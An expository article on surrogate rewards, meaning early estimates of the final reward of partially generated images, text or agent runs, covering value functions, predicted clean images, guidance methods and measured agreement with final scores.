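# Surrogate rewards: estimating the final quality of a generation before it is finished

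## What an unfinished output can tell us about its final score

A surrogate reward is an early estimate of the score that a generated image, text or agent run will get once it is complete. That score, called the final reward, comes from a test, a checking program or a reward model (a neural network that learns to grade outputs, usually from human comparisons). Developers use final rewards to train generators and to choose among their outputs. These graders work on finished outputs, which can take dozens of denoising steps, thousands of words or a long series of tool calls to produce. An early estimate lets a developer drop a poor candidate before generating the rest of it, or work out which step of a long generation helped or hurt the result.

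*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements in which generating outputs takes from roughly 70% to over 90% of the time of a training step. In the paper's own runs, which had shorter answers, the share was 49% to 58%.

### Three ways of generating

Ordinary language models generate text from left to right. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far, samples one and appends it. Generating n tokens therefore takes n calls to the model, and a token never changes once added. A partial generation consists of the prompt and a prefix, which is the part of the answer generated so far. For a software agent, the prefix also includes the commands the agent has issued and what the computer returned.

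Most image generators work by removing noise. *Understanding Diffusion Models* (Luo, 2022) describes a chain of states, each the same size as the data, that runs from a real image to pure random noise. A diffusion model learns to reverse this chain. A flow model learns a velocity field, which gives the direction in which to move a noisy image at each moment. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats the two as views of one process. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the flow model in which each training example is a mixture x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁ of a real image x₀ and noise x₁, and the network learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀ from the mixture. Generation starts from noise at t = 1 and moves to t = 0 in small steps, 40 by default for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A partial generation is the noisy image x_t, often in a compressed form that a decoder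 turns into pixels only at the end. From any x_t, the model can also estimate the finished picture in one step, which gives the predicted clean image.

Masked diffusion language models generate text by filling in blanks. The model starts from a sequence of blanks, fills them all, keeps a small number of the predictions, and repeats until no blank remains (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, 2026). *MDPO* (2025) explains that LLaDA, an open model of this type, fills every blank at each pass and then blanks out its lower-confidence tokens again. A partial generation can therefore have blanks anywhere, including at the first word. Because the model draws the tokens of each pass separately, they may not fit together. For example, a verb may be in the wrong form for its subject. Current models apply the procedure to one block at a time (32 tokens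 in LLaDA, 16 in NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion), so a long answer in progress consists of finished blocks followed by one with blanks.

### Why the reward comes only at the end

In the GenEval tasks on which Liu and colleagues train, a prompt might ask for four cups. An object detector counts the cups in the picture, and the reward is 1 minus the relative error in the count. The detector can't count cups while the picture is mostly noise. A coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, gets 1 or 0 after it submits a patch and the evaluator runs the tests. Until the agent submits, the evaluator has no patch to test. Formally, the reward in both cases is zero at every step except the last.

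A learned reward model is a less clear case because it will score half a paragraph as well as a whole one, but its usual training does not tie that partial score to the final result. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports that the scores of standard reward models are largely incoherent partway through a text and become meaningful only near its end.

### The value of a partial generation

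The natural target for a surrogate is the value. Write s for a partial generation and r for the final reward. Then

V(s) = E[ r(finished output) | s ],

the average final reward over all the ways in which the current generator might finish s. If half of the possible finishes of a proof attempt are correct, and correct proofs earn 1, the value is 0.5.

The value of an unfinished output is a forecast of its final score, not a grade for the work so far. A solution with an arithmetic slip in its second line can have a high value if the generator usually corrects the slip. The value can also be low after a faultless opening if the generator tends to make mistakes later. It depends on the generator, so the same prefix has a higher value for a stronger model, and training a model changes the value of every prefix.

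One can estimate the value of a partial generation by finishing it several times and averaging the rewards. Each completion is called a rollout, and the average is a Monte Carlo estimate. *Paraphrase Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) estimated the value of a half-written sentence by having the generator complete it N times, scoring each completion and taking the mean. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) did the same for mathematical reasoning, sampling nine new completions of each prefix from the language model. The estimate is unbiased even with a single rollout, meaning that its errors cancel out on average, but any one estimate can be far off. For a prefix with an even chance of success, the typical error is about 0.18 with 8 rollouts and 0.03 with 256.

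This approach takes a lot of computation. If a generator has 50 steps and we sample 8 finishes after every step but the last, each finish needs 49 more model calls after step 1, 48 after step 2, and so on down to 1. That adds up to 1,225 calls for one finish per step and 9,800 for eight, against 50 for the generation itself. The grader must also score 392 extra outputs. Kazemnejad and colleagues reduced the computation by estimating one value per reasoning step instead of one per token. With a model of 7 billion parameters, a round of training took up to twice as long, but the model reached the best accuracy of the standard method in less total time. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), Yao, Zeng and colleagues consider the approach impractical for long coding runs. Even where it takes too much computation for routine use, researchers use it to check estimates that take less. *VinePPO* uses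 256 finishes per state for this purpose, and *TPPO* (2026) samples finishes at fixed points along a response.

### The soft value

Many methods for images aim at a slightly different quantity. A developer who simply maximizes a reward may end up with outputs that score well and look like nothing the original model would produce. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model's distribution. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, show what the best generator then looks like: it produces each output with its original probability times exp(r/β), up to a constant. To generate from this new distribution step by step, one multiplies the original probability of each possible next state by exp(V_soft/β), where

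V_soft(s) = β log E[ exp(r/β) | s ]

is the soft value, and the average runs over the finishes of the original model.

If a partial generation's final reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and β = 0.5, the exponentials are exp(0) = 1 and exp(2) ≈ 7.39, which average about 4.19. The logarithm of this average is 1.43, and multiplying by β gives a soft value of 0.72. This is higher than the value, 0.5, because the exponential gives good finishes more weight. A second partial generation that is certain to score 0.6 has a value and a soft value of 0.6, so it ranks above the first by value but below it by soft value. As β grows, the soft value approaches the value, and as β shrinks, it approaches the reward of the best possible finish.

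Papers disagree on whether the difference between the ordinary value and the soft value matters in practice. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) trains a predictor of the ordinary value because training was more stable, and notes that the two agree to leading order in the size of the reward. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) objects that this replacement leaves an error that does not go away, and fits exp(r) directly. Both positions seem defensible, because the two values are close when rewards are small compared with β but can differ widely when rewards are large. In the second case the soft value depends on rare successes, which even Monte Carlo estimates often miss. For example, if each finish has a 1% chance of earning a reward of 1 and otherwise earns 0, the soft value at β = 0.1 is about 0.54, but an estimate from 8 finishes will be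 0 about 92% of the time.

### Four kinds of shortcut

Since the reference estimate costs so much, practical methods approximate it.

- Guess the finished output in one step, and score the guess.
- Give the unfinished output, as it stands, to a reward model made for finished ones.
- Train a predictor that maps partial generations to expected final rewards.
- Finish the output cheaply, with fewer steps or fewer samples than normal generation would use.

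### How to judge a surrogate

Researchers use several measures of how well a surrogate predicts the value, and these can disagree sharply. The most direct is the average size of the gap between the two. Pearson correlation measures how closely they follow a straight line, whatever its slope and intercept. Kendall's tau depends only on order. It is an average over all pairs of candidates, counting +1 for each pair the surrogate puts in the right order and −1 for each pair it reverses. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), a paper on predicting rewards from images, notes that without ties, a tau of 0.5 means that 75% of the pairs are in the right order.

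The table applies these measures to three invented surrogates for four candidates.

| | Value | Shifted | Reversed | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Candidate 3 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Candidate 4 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Average error | | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Correlation | | 1 | −1 | 0.80 |
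| Kendall's tau | | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The shifted surrogate has by far the largest error but always ranks the right candidate first, while the reversed one always ranks the wrong candidate first even though its estimates are close to the true scores. Errors like the shift arise easily. For example, a reward model may score every blurry picture too low by a similar amount, which makes the scores inaccurate without changing their order.

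How much accuracy a surrogate needs depends on its use. Yao and colleagues distinguish three levels for scores of unfinished coding runs. At the strictest level, the score equals the value, meaning the probability that the run will pass its tests. At the second, the score may be off by a constant that is the same for all candidates on a task, which is accurate enough for a training update that compares candidates with their group's average. At the third, the score only has to rank candidates correctly, which is enough for a search that keeps the best ones. The scores they used in training agree with the test results on roughly 60% to 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is equivalent to a Kendall's tau of 0.2 to 0.3 over the same pairs.

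One must be careful about what stands on the other side of the comparison. Most studies compare a surrogate with the reward of the one finish that actually followed, and that reward includes luck that no estimate could foresee. Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, offer a toy model that makes this visible. If the final score is a sum of L independent token scores, the sum over the first k tokens has a correlation of √(k/L) with the total. Halfway through, that is 0.71, and a correlation of 0.8 requires 64% of the text. In this model the partial sum is already a perfect guide to the value, so 0.71 is the most that any surrogate could reach at the halfway point. (Real rewards are rarely sums of this kind. A checker may look at nothing but the last line.)

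Pooling candidates from different prompts can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a predictor look better than it is. The trained value network that Kazemnejad and colleagues examined explained 70% to 90% of the variance in results, which is normally a sign of a good predictor. But when they used it to pick the best of five possible next steps from the same point, it did little better than chance for most of training. This is probably because telling easy problems from hard ones is enough to explain much of the variance, while choosing among the five steps requires detecting small differences within one problem.

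For a search that discards candidates early, the most relevant measure is the probability that the eventual best candidate survives the cut. Kendall's tau is an imperfect substitute because it weights mistakes at the bottom of the list the same as mistakes at the top. With eight candidates, swapping only the top two leaves tau at 0.93, but a search that keeps one candidate would discard the best. Cheshmi and colleagues bound the risk of losing it by (N − 1)·exp(−Δ²/4σ²), where N is the number of candidates, Δ is the expected lead of the best one in the early score, and σ is the size of the noise. For 16 candidates, the bound is 27% when the lead is four times the noise and about 0.2% when it is six times. At twice the noise, the formula gives a number above 1, so it provides no guarantee. The bound also assumes that the early scores have the right order on average, which is uncertain for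 a new surrogate, and a high correlation does not by itself ensure a large lead.

### How training uses rewards

Most of the training methods in this field are policy-gradient methods. The generator produces outputs, a grader scores them, and the update makes each choice along the way more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, that is, how much better the choice was than the average choice from the same state. In symbols, the update follows the average of

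Σ_t A(s_t, a_t) · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t),

where π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the generator gave to choice a_t in state s_t, and A is the advantage. For text, adding a token leads to exactly one new prefix, so before the end the advantage is simply the change in value, V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). A good surrogate for V would therefore let the update credit each step separately. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, trains a second network to supply these values.

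Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the second network. For each prompt the generator produces a group of G finished outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, and output i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Every step of output i receives this same number. If the rewards equalled the values in the table, the four advantages would be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, although it took as much compute to generate as any other.

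With images, a "choice" is the next, slightly less noisy picture. A flow model normally makes no random choices after the initial noise, so the Flow-GRPO method of Liu and colleagues adds randomness at each step while preserving the overall distribution of images. To save time, it trains on images made in 10 steps and uses the full 40 only after training. Accuracy on GenEval rose from 63% to 95%, so one reward shared by all of an image's steps can be enough to learn from. But the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) points out that a shared reward gives equal credit to the early steps, which settle the layout, and the late steps, which refine the details, whatever each contributed. Several methods in the survey instead estimate a reward for each step, such as the gain in a surrogate score from one step to the next.

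The GRPO formula removes some surrogate errors but not others. Subtracting the group mean removes the shifted surrogate's offset, so its advantages are exactly right. The stretched surrogate also ranks the candidates perfectly, but its one inflated score pulls up the mean, and the advantages become −0.63, −0.58, −0.52 and 1.73. Candidate 3's true score is above the group's average, but its advantage is negative, so the update would make it less likely.

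## Scoring a one-step guess of the finished image

An ordinary reward model can score the predicted clean image, which a diffusion or flow model guesses from a noisy one in a single network call. This is a common surrogate reward for images. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pass the noisy image x_t through the generator's network.
2. Remove the noise that the network predicts. The result is the predicted clean image, x̂₀.
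3. If the generator works on compressed images, run its decoder D to turn x̂₀ into pixels.
4. Give the decoded picture and the prompt to the reward model.

The surrogate reward is therefore r(D(x̂₀)). The reward model needs no retraining because its input is a noise-free image, like those it was trained to score.

### The guess in a diffusion model

In the notation of Luo, a noisy image is a mixture

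x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε,

where x₀ is the clean image, ε is standard normal noise, and ᾱ_t falls from 1 for a clean image to nearly 0 for pure noise. During generation the true ε is unknown, but the network has learned to predict it. Solving for x₀ and inserting the prediction ε_θ gives

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t.

Many different clean images could have produced the same x_t, each with different noise, so x_t alone does not determine the clean image. Training penalizes the squared error of the noise prediction, which is lowest in expectation when the network predicts the average noise given x_t, so a well-trained ε_θ predicts that average. Since x₀ depends linearly on the noise for a given x_t, x̂₀ is the average of all clean images compatible with x_t, weighted by their probability given x_t.

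Tweedie's formula, a result from statistics, leads to the same conclusion. Suppose we observe a hidden quantity μ with normal noise of variance σ², and call the observation z. Then

E[μ | z] = z + σ² · d/dz log p(z),

where p(z) is the density of the observations. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, which applies the formula to overestimated effects in genetics, stresses that it requires no knowledge of how μ itself is distributed. For images, the hidden quantity is √ᾱ_t · x₀ and the variance is 1−ᾱ_t, so

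E[x₀ | x_t] = (x_t + (1−ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p(x_t)) / √ᾱ_t.

This matches the first formula if ∇ log p(x_t) = −ε_θ / √(1−ᾱ_t), so a network that predicts noise has also learned the one unknown quantity in Tweedie's formula.

Consider an "image" of a single pixel that is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Let √ᾱ_t = 0.6 and √(1−ᾱ_t) = 0.8, and suppose the noisy pixel is 0.5. If the clean pixel was 1, the noise was −0.125. If it was −1, the noise was 1.375, which is less likely. Bayes' rule gives the two cases probabilities of 72% and 28%. A perfect network predicts the average noise, 0.297, and the guess is

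(0.5 − 0.8 × 0.297) / 0.6 = 0.44.

This equals the average of the pixel's possible values, 0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × (−1), but no finished image has a pixel of 0.44. In a real picture, the same averaging produces blur. The surrogate is therefore the score of the average image, whereas the value is the average score of the possible finished images. If a reward model gives 1 to any pixel above zero and 0 to the rest, the guess scores 1 although the value is 0.72. The two are certain to agree only when the reward is a linear function of the image.

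Two common features of image generators weaken the link to Tweedie's formula. If the generator works on compressed images, x̂₀ is an average of compressed images, and decoding it does not give the average of the decoded images. Most text-to-image systems also strengthen the prompt's influence by computing predictions with and without the prompt, then extrapolating from the unprompted prediction past the prompted one. The result is no longer an exact average.

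### The guess in a flow model

For the flow models introduced above, x_t = (1−t)·x₀ + t·x₁, where x₁ is pure noise, and the network predicts the velocity v = x₁ − x₀. Subtracting t times the velocity gives

x_t − t·v = (1−t)·x₀ + t·x₁ − t·x₁ + t·x₀ = x₀,

so the guess is x̂₀ = x_t − t·v_θ. For example, with x₀ = 0.8, x₁ = −0.4 and t = 0.25, the noisy pixel is 0.5 and the velocity is −1.2, and 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.8. The real network again predicts an average, so this x̂₀ is also the average of the compatible clean images. One must subtract the velocity here and not the predicted noise: x_t − t·x̂₁ equals (1−t)·x̂₀, a dimmed copy of the guess.

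### What the guess costs

The generator has to call its network on x_t anyway to take the next step, so computing the guess x̂₀ adds only a subtraction and a division. Some samplers, such as the widely used DDIM, already compute x̂₀ and build the next noisy image from it.

Decoding and scoring add to the running time. In SDXL, a widely used image generator, the compressed image has 4 × 128 × 128 numbers and the decoded one has 3 × 1024 × 1024, or 48 times as many. In *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models*, Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad (2025) ran a search with four candidates at a time, decoding and scoring the guesses every five steps. It took 21.7 times as long as plain sampling. The extra candidates and network calls explain a factor of about 5, and most of the rest is probably decoding and scoring.

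### Steering a frozen generator

The score of the guess has a further use because one can often differentiate it. The network, the decoder and many reward models are differentiable functions, so the chain rule gives the gradient of r(D(x̂₀)) with respect to x_t, that is, the small change in the noisy image that would raise the score fastest. (This does not work for a grader that counts objects, since a count does not change smoothly.)

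The calculation has to run backward through the generator's network as well, because changing x_t also changes the predicted noise. In the one-pixel example, raising x_t by 0.1 raises the guess by about 0.076. Treating the predicted noise as fixed would give 0.167, more than twice as much.

Diffusion posterior sampling, a method from 2022, uses such gradients to reconstruct an image from a damaged measurement y, for instance a blurred photograph. *Sequential Posterior Sampling with Diffusion Models* (2024) sets out the calculation. By Bayes' rule, the direction in which to move the noisy image has two parts:

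∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t).

The generator supplies the first. The second requires an average over all clean images compatible with x_t, but the method uses only x̂₀ instead. If the measurement noise is normally distributed, this means reducing the squared difference between y and x̂₀ after the same damage is applied to x̂₀.

Let the reward r be log p(y | x₀), the log-probability of the measurement given a finished image. The exact second term is then the gradient of the soft value with β = 1. Diffusion posterior sampling replaces the soft value with r(x̂₀).

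*Gaussian is All You Need* (2024) notes that the replacement used in this approach can become inaccurate near full noise, and that running gradients back through the network takes much more time and memory. Later methods try to avoid one or both problems.

- *Efficient Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Noisy Inverse Problems* (2025) builds a most-probable estimate of the image into a DDIM-like sampler.
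- *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* (2026) covers only measurements that depend linearly on the image. It splits the problem into separate directions, follows the data where the signal is strong enough and relies on the generator elsewhere. In return it offers a proof that the sampler is consistent.

The 2022 method is still in use. *Diffusion Graph Posterior Sampling for Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2026) applies it to electrical impedance tomography, which images the inside of an object from electrical measurements on its surface.

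Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, extended the idea from measurements to almost any differentiable grader. Earlier guidance methods had used classifiers trained on noisy images. One group had even retrained CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text, from scratch on noisy inputs. Bansal and colleagues instead let ordinary networks judge the predicted clean image, and changed the noise prediction to

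ε̂ = ε_θ + s(t) · ∇ loss(x̂₀),

where the loss measures how far the guess is from what the user asked for and s(t) sets the strength. With this rule they steered Stable Diffusion using CLIP, a segmentation network, a face recognizer and an object detector.

Strong guidance pushed images away from anything natural faster than the generator could correct them. To counter this, Bansal and colleagues added noise back after each step and repeated the step. The CLIP experiment used eight repetitions, which multiplies the number of network calls by eight. They also describe an update that takes less compute and requires no gradient through the generator. It changes x̂₀ directly until the grader scores it highly enough, then works out which noise prediction would have produced the changed image.

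Newer guidance methods that need no training, such as *Training-free Dense-Aligned Diffusion Guidance for Modular Conditional Image Synthesis* (2025), still start from the predicted clean image. Goyal and colleagues combined gradients with a search over several candidates and compared this method with universal guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 51 animal prompts and a reward model for visual appeal. Universal guidance raised the reward by 26% over plain sampling but raised FID, a measure of the distance between two sets of images, by 74%. The combined method raised the reward by 61% and FID by only 3%. It did less well on a second measure of distance, which rose to 3.1 times its original level, compared with 3.7 times for universal guidance. The combined method also took about 41 times as long as plain sampling, so part of its lead may come from the extra computation.

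### Training on a late guess

Guidance must be repeated for every image. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, used the same gradient to change the generator itself. They first trained a reward model, ImageReward, on about 137,000 human comparisons of images, and then introduced reward feedback learning (ReFL), which computes its loss as follows:

1. Start from random noise and a prompt, and choose a stopping point at random among the last 10 of 40 steps.
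2. Generate up to that point without recording gradients.
3. Take one more step with gradients, and predict the clean image from it.
4. Decode the prediction and score it with the reward model.
5. Convert the score into a loss, and run the gradient back through the reward model, the decoder and the one recorded step into the generator's weights.

The loss is λ·φ(r), with λ = 0.001. The paper gives φ as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The reward must enter with a minus sign, since otherwise minimizing the loss would lower the reward. Each round also includes an update with the generator's original training loss on real images, to limit overfitting.

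Xu and colleagues chose late steps because the scores of earlier guesses did not yet separate good images from bad ones. They picked among the late steps at random because training only on the last one was unstable and gave bad results. Since generation still runs through at least 30 of the 40 steps, the guess saves little time. It mainly saves memory, because the computer stores the intermediate results of one step instead of 40 for the backward calculation.

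In a test with 466 prompts from real users, human judges preferred the trained model's images to those of the original, Stable Diffusion 1.4, in 58.8% of comparisons. The best competing method, fine-tuning on a filtered set of images, reached 55.2%. These gains are modest, and the reward model itself limits them because it agreed with human choices on only 65% of pairs.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) later tried to extend this kind of training to noisier states. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, they start from a finished image, add known noise, and have the network predict the clean image again. They report that this gives a reliable reward at every noise level, but their printed formula gives little reason to expect that. The network still receives only x_t, so its best prediction is still an average over all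 images compatible with x_t, even when the original image is known.

### Finishing in a few coarse steps

As a compromise between a one-step guess and a full rollout, the sampler can finish the image in a few large steps. At each step, it predicts the clean image and then moves to a lower noise level consistent with that prediction.

In the one-pixel example, the first guess was 0.44, with predicted noise 0.297. A DDIM step to ᾱ = 0.8 combines the two into a new noisy pixel of 0.894 × 0.44 + 0.447 × 0.297 ≈ 0.52. Because much less noise remains, the pixel is now almost certainly 1, and the second guess is 0.98. Two steps have produced something close to a possible finished image, whereas one step gave an average. But this finish doesn't reflect the 28% chance that the pixel would be −1. To represent that chance, we need several finishes with some randomness in them.

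Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward*, do this to train a generator that makes an image in a single step. They add noise to one of its images and run K short chains of S steps each from the noisy state, using a frozen multi-step model. A reward model scores the K results, and result k gets the weight

w_k = exp(r_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/τ).

The training signal is the weighted sum of the K reward gradients, divided by τ. This approximates the gradient of the soft value divided by β, where β = τ. At the paper's setting of τ = 0.01, four finishes that score 0.22, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.24 get weights of 7%, 20%, 20% and 53%.

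In a diffusion model, the chains differ because each step adds fresh noise. A flow model adds no such noise, so Wu and colleagues give each chain its own random schedule of steps. These chains then differ because of the errors from taking large steps, which may be a poor substitute for the real variety of images compatible with x_t.

The table shows how the number and length of the chains affected the trained SDXL generator. PickScore was the training reward, and ImageReward is a separate check. Lower FID is better.

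| Chains (K) | Steps per chain (S) | PickScore | ImageReward | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 22.6 | 0.80 | 24.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 22.8 | 0.86 | 22.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 23.1 | 0.92 | 20.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 22.8 | 0.90 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 23.5 | 1.04 | 18.8 |

Longer chains helped, and four chains of four steps did best on every measure. Training with a single one-step guess left ImageReward slightly below the starting model's 0.83. The row with four one-step chains is puzzling. According to the formulas in the paper's appendix, a one-step chain contains no randomness, so four of them should produce the same image and give the same training signal as one. Either the code adds randomness that the formulas leave out, or training runs differ this much by chance, in which case the smaller differences in the table mean little.

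Suppose a generator with 50 steps needs an estimate after every step but the last, as in the earlier calculation for full rollouts. The costs are then:

| Way of finishing | Network calls | Calls beyond normal generation | Images to decode and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49 | 0 | 49 |
| Five steps, or fewer near the end | 235 | 186 | 49 |
| All remaining steps | 1,225 | 1,176 | 49 |

The numbers in the second column are smaller because the generator makes the first call of each finish anyway. Four random five-step finishes from each state would need 744 extra network calls, only about a third fewer than one full rollout from each state, and would produce four times as many images to decode and score (196). Training on the gradient adds a backward pass through every step of every chain. Wu and colleagues' method uses four chains of four steps, so each generator update backpropagates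 through 16 steps.

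## How far scores of guessed images agree with final scores

Even the best possible guess can get a misleading score, because the guess is an average of the possible finished images. Whether the score is too high or too low depends on the reward.

Suppose a pixel will finish at 1 or −1 with equal chance, so the guess is their average, 0. With the reward r(x) = x², the guess scores 0 but both possible final values score 1, so the surrogate is too low. With r(x) = 1 − x², the guess scores 1 but both final values score 0, so the surrogate is too high. These errors occur even though the generator and the grader both work as intended.

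The difference E[r(x)] − r(E[x]) is called the Jensen gap. In *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser Training*, Tinits and Mann (2025) study it in networks that learn to remove noise from computer-rendered images. Applying a nonlinear function to noisy training targets biases what such a network learns, but they show that the bias is small for some functions. The gap should also be small for some rewards, since it depends on how strongly the reward curves over the range of possible final images.

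### The size of the gap

A Taylor expansion gives an estimate of the gap. Let m be the average image and x a possible finish. Let g be the slope of the reward at m, and H its curvature there (the matrix of second derivatives). Close to m,

r(x) ≈ r(m) + g·(x − m) + ½ (x − m)ᵀ H (x − m).

Averaging over all finishes removes the middle term, because x − m averages to zero. The last term becomes ½ tr(HΣ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the finishes, which describes their spread. The result is

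E[r] ≈ r(m) + ½ tr(HΣ).

For a single pixel, the correction is half the curvature times the variance. For a whole image, the trace sums these products over all directions in which the image can change. Undecided detail therefore contributes to the gap only where the reward curves. In the example above, the variance is 1 and the curvature is 2 or −2, so the correction is +1 or −1. The formula is exact here because both rewards are quadratic.

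At low noise, the possible finishes are nearly identical, so Σ is close to zero and the gap almost vanishes for any smooth reward. If a pixel's clean values in a flow model follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance that remains at time t is t² / ((1−t)² + t²). For the reward x², the Jensen gap equals this variance, which is 0.99 at t = 0.9, 0.5 at t = 0.5 and 0.01 at t = 0.1.

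At high noise, the gap can be large, and the formula becomes unreliable because many finishes lie far from m. For example, the earlier reward, which is 1 for any pixel above zero and 0 otherwise, is flat around the guess of 0.44. H is therefore zero and the formula predicts no gap, but the guess scores 1 and the value is 0.72.

The gap can affect the ranking of candidates only if it differs between them, as it may when one has much more undecided detail than another. Suppose the reward is x², candidate A has a guess of 0.6 and a variance of 0.05, and candidate B has a guess of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. A's guess scores 0.36 and B's scores 0.25, but their values are 0.41 and 0.50, so the surrogate wrongly ranks A first.

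A learned reward model adds a separate error because it was trained only on finished images, so its score for a blurry guess is an extrapolation. The Jensen gap would remain even if the model scored blurry images exactly as people do. In practice, comparing early scores with final scores measures both errors together.

### One finish or many

The formula for the gap assumes that the remaining sampling steps are random. Most flow models and some common diffusion samplers add no noise after the start, so each noisy image leads to exactly one finished image. The noisy image's value is then the reward of that finished image, which is generally not the average image.

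In the earlier one-pixel example, a deterministic sampler always turns the noisy pixel value 0.5 into 1. With the linear reward r(x) = x, the guessed image scores 0.44. This equals the average reward of random finishes, so there is no Jensen gap, but the deterministic sampler's final image scores 1.

Yeh, Lee and Chen (2024), in *Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons*, derive the difference between the average reward of random finishes and the reward of the deterministic endpoint. Let h(x, u) be the reward of the endpoint that the deterministic sampler reaches from a noisy image x at noise level u. Let p be the probability density of noisy images at that level, and let β set how much fresh noise the random sampler adds. (This β is unrelated to the penalty weight in the soft value.) Then

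average reward of random finishes − h(x_t, t) = E[ ∫₀ᵗ βu² (∇h · ∇log p + ∇²h) du ],

where the expectation runs over the paths of the random sampler.

The term ∇²h is the sum of the curvatures of h in all directions. It plays the same role as ½ tr(HΣ). Over a short stretch du, the sampler adds noise with variance 2βu² du in every direction, and half this variance times the total curvature is βu² ∇²h du. The other term arises because the random sampler compensates for the added noise by moving the image towards more probable images, which also changes its reward.

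The difference disappears as β goes to zero, since the random sampler then becomes the deterministic one. It can be large if the endpoint lies on a sharp peak of the reward. Random finishes then land around the peak and score lower, so the endpoint's reward overestimates theirs.

Yeh and colleagues also conclude that the two rewards nearly agree when the curvatures of the reward itself add up to about zero. This requires further assumptions:

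- Noisy images approximately follow a normal distribution.
- The endpoint is approximately a rescaled copy of the noisy image.
- Rescaling an image does not change its reward.

The assumption about the endpoint is implausible at high noise, where the noisy image looks like static and the endpoint does not, so the conclusion is only a rough guide.

They also used Stable Diffusion 1.5, with prompts naming 45 animals, to measure the difference between the average reward of random finishes and the reward of one deterministic finish. They computed the deterministic finish in 20 steps, in 4 steps, or in one step with a consistency model, which is a network trained to jump from a noisy image straight to the deterministic endpoint. Its output therefore approximates that endpoint rather than the average image. The table gives the standard deviation of the difference at several noise levels, with generation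 starting at about 14.6.

| Finish | Seconds | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 3 | Noise 7 | Noise 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 1.94 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 4 steps | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Consistency model | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

The reward is probably the aesthetic score that the paper's other tests on these prompts use. Aesthetic scores of ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4 images in the paper have a standard deviation of 0.56, so an error of 0.40 near the start is large and an error of 0.08 near the end is small.

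Going from 4 to 20 steps takes almost five times as long but barely reduces the error at most noise levels. Most of the remaining error probably comes from using one finished image to represent the many possible ones, which extra steps cannot fix.

A less accurate estimate can still be the better choice when time is short. At each step, Yeh and colleagues' search method draws several random noises, scores the endpoint each would lead to, and combines the noises, giving more weight to the better ones. In five minutes on one graphics card, the search reached an average aesthetic score of 6.72 with 20-step finishes and 7.27 with the consistency model, whose faster estimates left time for 64 generation steps instead of 16. The two runs also used different amounts of fresh noise, so the gain may not come entirely from speed.

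### Measured agreement on full-length generators

In *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models* (2025), Yu, Song and colleagues measured how well scores of guessed images rank candidates for the same prompt. They generated 20 images for each of 100 prompts with Flux.1-dev, an open text-to-image flow model, using 35 steps per image. They scored the guessed images at steps 7, 14 and 21 and compared the rankings with those of the finished images. They repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and SDXL.

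Besides Kendall's tau, they report recall, which is the probability that the candidate with the best final score is in the top fraction γ at the early step, averaged over γ from 0.1 to 0.9. Random scores would give a recall of about 0.5.

| Generator | Tau, step 7 | Tau, step 14 | Tau, step 21 | Recall, step 7 | Recall, step 14 | Recall, step 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1-dev | 0.258 | 0.521 | 0.693 | 0.712 | 0.863 | 0.944 |
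| SD 3 Medium | 0.253 | 0.535 | 0.708 | 0.637 | 0.833 | 0.927 |
| SDXL | 0.274 | 0.463 | 0.591 | 0.679 | 0.799 | 0.888 |

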